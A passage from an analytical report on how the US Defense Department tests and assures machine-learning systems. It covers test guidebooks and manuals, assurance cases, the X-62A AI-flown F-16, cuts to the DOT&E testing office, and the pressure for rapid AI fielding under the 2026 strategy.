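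RAND could also have drawn ideas from the commission. NSCAI was among the organizations that RAND's team interviewed between April and August 2019. The commission published its interim report on November 4, before the study came out, and the study cites it. Tarraf's October 2019 essay was also a response to the commission's call for ideas. Because the two groups had so much contact, their agreement on testing is weaker confirmation than if they had investigated separately.

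## Can the Pentagon now test machine-learning systems adequately?

By late 2026 DoD had much better instructions for testing machine learning than in 2019, but it still could not test many such systems thoroughly enough for safety-critical use. DoD acknowledges this limitation in its guidance. In 2025 it cut the staff of DOT&E, the office that independently oversees operational testing, and in 2026 it made speed the main aim of its AI strategy.

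### The Air Force review of 2023

The Department of the Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to study how it tested AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the Air Force relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. The lack of formal guidance made it hard for the study committee to assess current practice. Most of the projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial methods, so the testing was not necessarily careless. But each team had worked out its own approach, and the results would not carry over to the Air Force as a whole.

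The committee called for "much greater investments" in AI testing, partly because earlier testing had been "notoriously under-resourced". It found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. The JAIC had faced a similar problem across DoD. The committee recommended that the Air Force put a general or senior civilian in charge.

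The National Academies gave reasons to be both more and less concerned about adversarial examples than RAND was. Making a model more resistant to attack often lowers its normal performance, and defenses against known attacks fail against new ones. However, much of the published research assumes that the attacker has free access to the model, which ordinary military security should prevent. Restricting access is only a partial safeguard, because an input that fools one network often fools others.

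### What the 2025 guidebook tells a program to do

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) starts from the position that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers can fly an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and infer how it will behave in between, because they know from physics where its behavior changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail. Its failures can be scattered among conditions it handles well, so tests at selected points tend to make it look more predictable than it is.

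DoD's approach has four steps. For software that finds missile launchers in satellite images, they would work roughly like this:

1. Testers examine the data. They check that the images cover the terrain, weather and targets the system will encounter, that the labels are correct, and that nobody has tampered with them.
2. They evaluate the model on its own. They compare its results on new images with its results on the training images, check that its precision and recall suit the mission, and look for small changes that cause large errors.
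3. They test the complete system, including its sensors and the analysts who use it. They also test any safeguards that are supposed to catch bad outputs.
4. They track the system in service and decide when it needs retraining.

DoD advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. They can establish the average by testing a planned sample of conditions. To find the worst cases, they have to use the result of each test to choose the next.

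The guidebook addresses retraining, one of the main difficulties RAND identified. It advises programs to expect to repeat the steps and to keep test staff and equipment that they would normally give up once a system enters service. This lets programs plan for retesting but doesn't reduce the work involved. DoD warns that the extra work will probably raise costs and lengthen schedules.

The guidebook is less helpful on shifting data. The Department of Defense recommends watching for "drift", a gradual or sudden change in performance as conditions depart from those in training. But it acknowledges that measures for comparing a data set with a system's expected operating environment are "generally lacking", so experts will have to rely on judgment early in development.

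DoD describes a safeguard called runtime assurance, which works much like a runtime shield. When the machine-learning model seems unreliable, a monitor switches to a less capable but more dependable program. Testers still have to show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works, and that the backup can do the job.

DoD also wants programs to test people and machines as a team. For example, if a person and an AI-controlled sensor watch a large area together, testers need to know who decides which part each one watches and whether handovers work. A good result in one trial proves little if the team reached it for bad reasons. DoD considers measures of this teamwork incomplete and still a subject of research.

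Programs do not have to follow the guidebook. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page from the same testing office, describes formally approved policy as "not yet available". In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

### Firmer rules for operational testing

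Operational testers have binding rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This prevents developers from gradually tuning a system to a test they know. The set must include unfamiliar conditions, and testers may expand it over time.

Program managers must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers have to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and respond when it does something unexpected.

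The manual leaves testers to define how much testing is enough for each system, the question RAND and NSCAI left open. It also excludes generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error). DoD plans to add both when test procedures mature.

### Turning test results into an argument

Even after good tests, someone has to decide whether the separate results justify using the system. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed claims-based assurance as a method for making this decision. Most of them worked in DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the JAIC's successor.

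Developers start with the overall claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They break this into smaller claims and collect evidence for each. For the launcher software, one claim might be that it finds 95% of launchers in a certain region, and the evidence might include tests on independent images and on camouflaged vehicles. The evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claims make up an "assurance case", which the responsible officials accept or reject. After fielding, a major change to the system or a newly discovered risk can reopen the case.

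The method is most useful for exposing gaps between specialties. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software passes a standard security test. Neither the board nor the security testers may have checked whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

However, the framework only organizes evidence. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe test methods. Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in it and have accepted the case. Officials under pressure to field a system could accept a weak case, and it would still count as assured.

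*Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends more practical changes. Wallin says DoD should identify risky AI by the features that make it hard to test, rather than by a general definition or vendors' reports. He also says contracts should require vendors to disclose which parts of a product use such AI. These measures would help with a problem in RAND's testing-budget rule (T-5), which could miss a machine-learning component inside a larger weapon.

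Wallin also wants operators to work with developers early, and testers to have shared, validated simulation tools. He asks DoD to turn ethical principles such as "equitability" into things testers can measure. Finally, he recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash does not endanger a pilot.

### A fighter jet under machine-learning control

The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, shows what careful testing can achieve in a safety-critical role. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that machine-learning software had flown the jet in close-range practice combat against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which began in December 2022. Safety pilots on board could switch the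 AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

This achievement shows that engineers can revise learned software quickly and still fly it safely when a reliable backup is available. It provides much less evidence about flying without a backup. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with unchanged software, the formula used earlier for missile-launcher tests would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 13% per flight. The software did change, so each version flew fewer than 21 times.

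Without a pilot, there would also be no one on board to notice a failure that no automatic monitor was designed to catch, and the pilot is the person best placed to do so. Developers often train air-combat software with reinforcement learning, which DoD's operational testing manual does not yet cover.

### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office previously had 126 authorized civilian posts, so some were apparently vacant.

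Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered DoD from deploying the best systems quickly (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News put the testing office's total annual cost at about $377 million.

The reorganization abolished DOT&E's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Officials there had sponsored research on testing AI and continuously changing systems, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). DOT&E had written the operational testing manual less than six months before the cuts.

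The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). By January 2026 the testing office had recovered to 45 civilian posts. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

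The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, according to Military Times.

GAO's audit covered weapons in general. It did not measure the effect on AI testing or identify a faulty weapon that had gone undetected. But DoD's guidance calls for more testing of AI throughout a system's life, and independent oversight of that testing needs people with the right expertise.

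An earlier GAO review found that DoD's test policies did not fully reflect good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. GAO made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). One, which DoD agreed to, would require testers to plan for repeated, integrated testing, but GAO still listed it as open in March 2026.

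### Is slow testing a risk in itself?

The Department of War (2026), as DoD has also called itself since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. DoD also wants access to vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release.

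The board can therefore set aside much of the progress made since 2019. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, but DoD wrote the detailed AI procedures itself and could presumably waive many of them. The board's authority to grant waivers is not evidence of how often it does so.

Hegseth argues that delay also endangers troops. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In a later speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers to AI, including those in testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

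He has a point, because troops who wait for a better warning system have to keep using a worse one, and the National Academies also warned against staying "frozen in place". But he assumes that the new system is better, and DoD needs tests to find that out.

Critics in Congress fear that DoD will discover a system's problems only after troops depend on it. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the DOT&E cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that they would expose troops to untested systems. In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called it "dangerous" to weaken the office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

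Speed and testing do not always conflict. The National Academies committee expected rigorous testing to help the Air Force field more AI, because users would have good reason to trust it. Early testing can also find faults while they are still easy to fix. Speed and testing conflict most near the end of development, when a program has a working system and lacks only the test evidence to support fielding it.

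Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, creates a team led by the head of the CDAO to assess AI models across DoD. The team will develop a department-wide framework that must include performance standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The framework must also cover testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles, according to Lawfare.

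AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework. DoD then has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and the team ends by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Congress has ordered a common way of assessing AI, but DoD can deploy many models before the framework is due.

One draft provision from the House Armed Services Committee for fiscal 2027 would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, while another would create a framework for deploying models rapidly.

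### RAND's forecast and the deployments so far

Tarraf and colleagues expected investments begun in 2019 to lead to wide deployment on different schedules for their three classes of AI.

| Class | RAND's forecast | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Within 5 years, by about 2024 | Chatbots available across DoD since December 2025 |
| Mission-support | Mostly 5 to 10 years, about 2024–2029 | Project Maven in wide use |
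| Operational | Mostly more than 10 years, after about 2029 | Too early to judge |

The clearest enterprise example is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD's 3 million personnel access to commercial generative AI, though not all of them necessarily use it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates its launch to December 2025. The Air Force's Personnel Center reported in September 2026 that DoD had added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini. The platform arrived about a year after RAND's five-year mark, but it is a poor test of the forecast because it did not result from an investment made in 2019.

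The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, said in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, which fits RAND's range for mission support. The X-62A flights were experiments, so they do not count as deployment of operational AI. The order of deployment that RAND predicted, from the office to the battlefield, looks broadly right so far.

None of this shows that testing has caught up. An organization can deploy a system because it has good evidence that the system works, because mistakes would do little harm, or because its leaders accept the risk. GenAI.mil reached the whole department a year after DoD excluded generative AI from its operational testing manual. In the same year as the rollout, DoD's guidebook described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

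Wide use can reveal faults, but only if someone checks the answers and records the errors. Even a good record in office work would be weak evidence that a system will work in combat. A clerk can check a chatbot's answer against another source, while an air-defense crew may have only seconds to decide whether the software has misidentified an aircraft.
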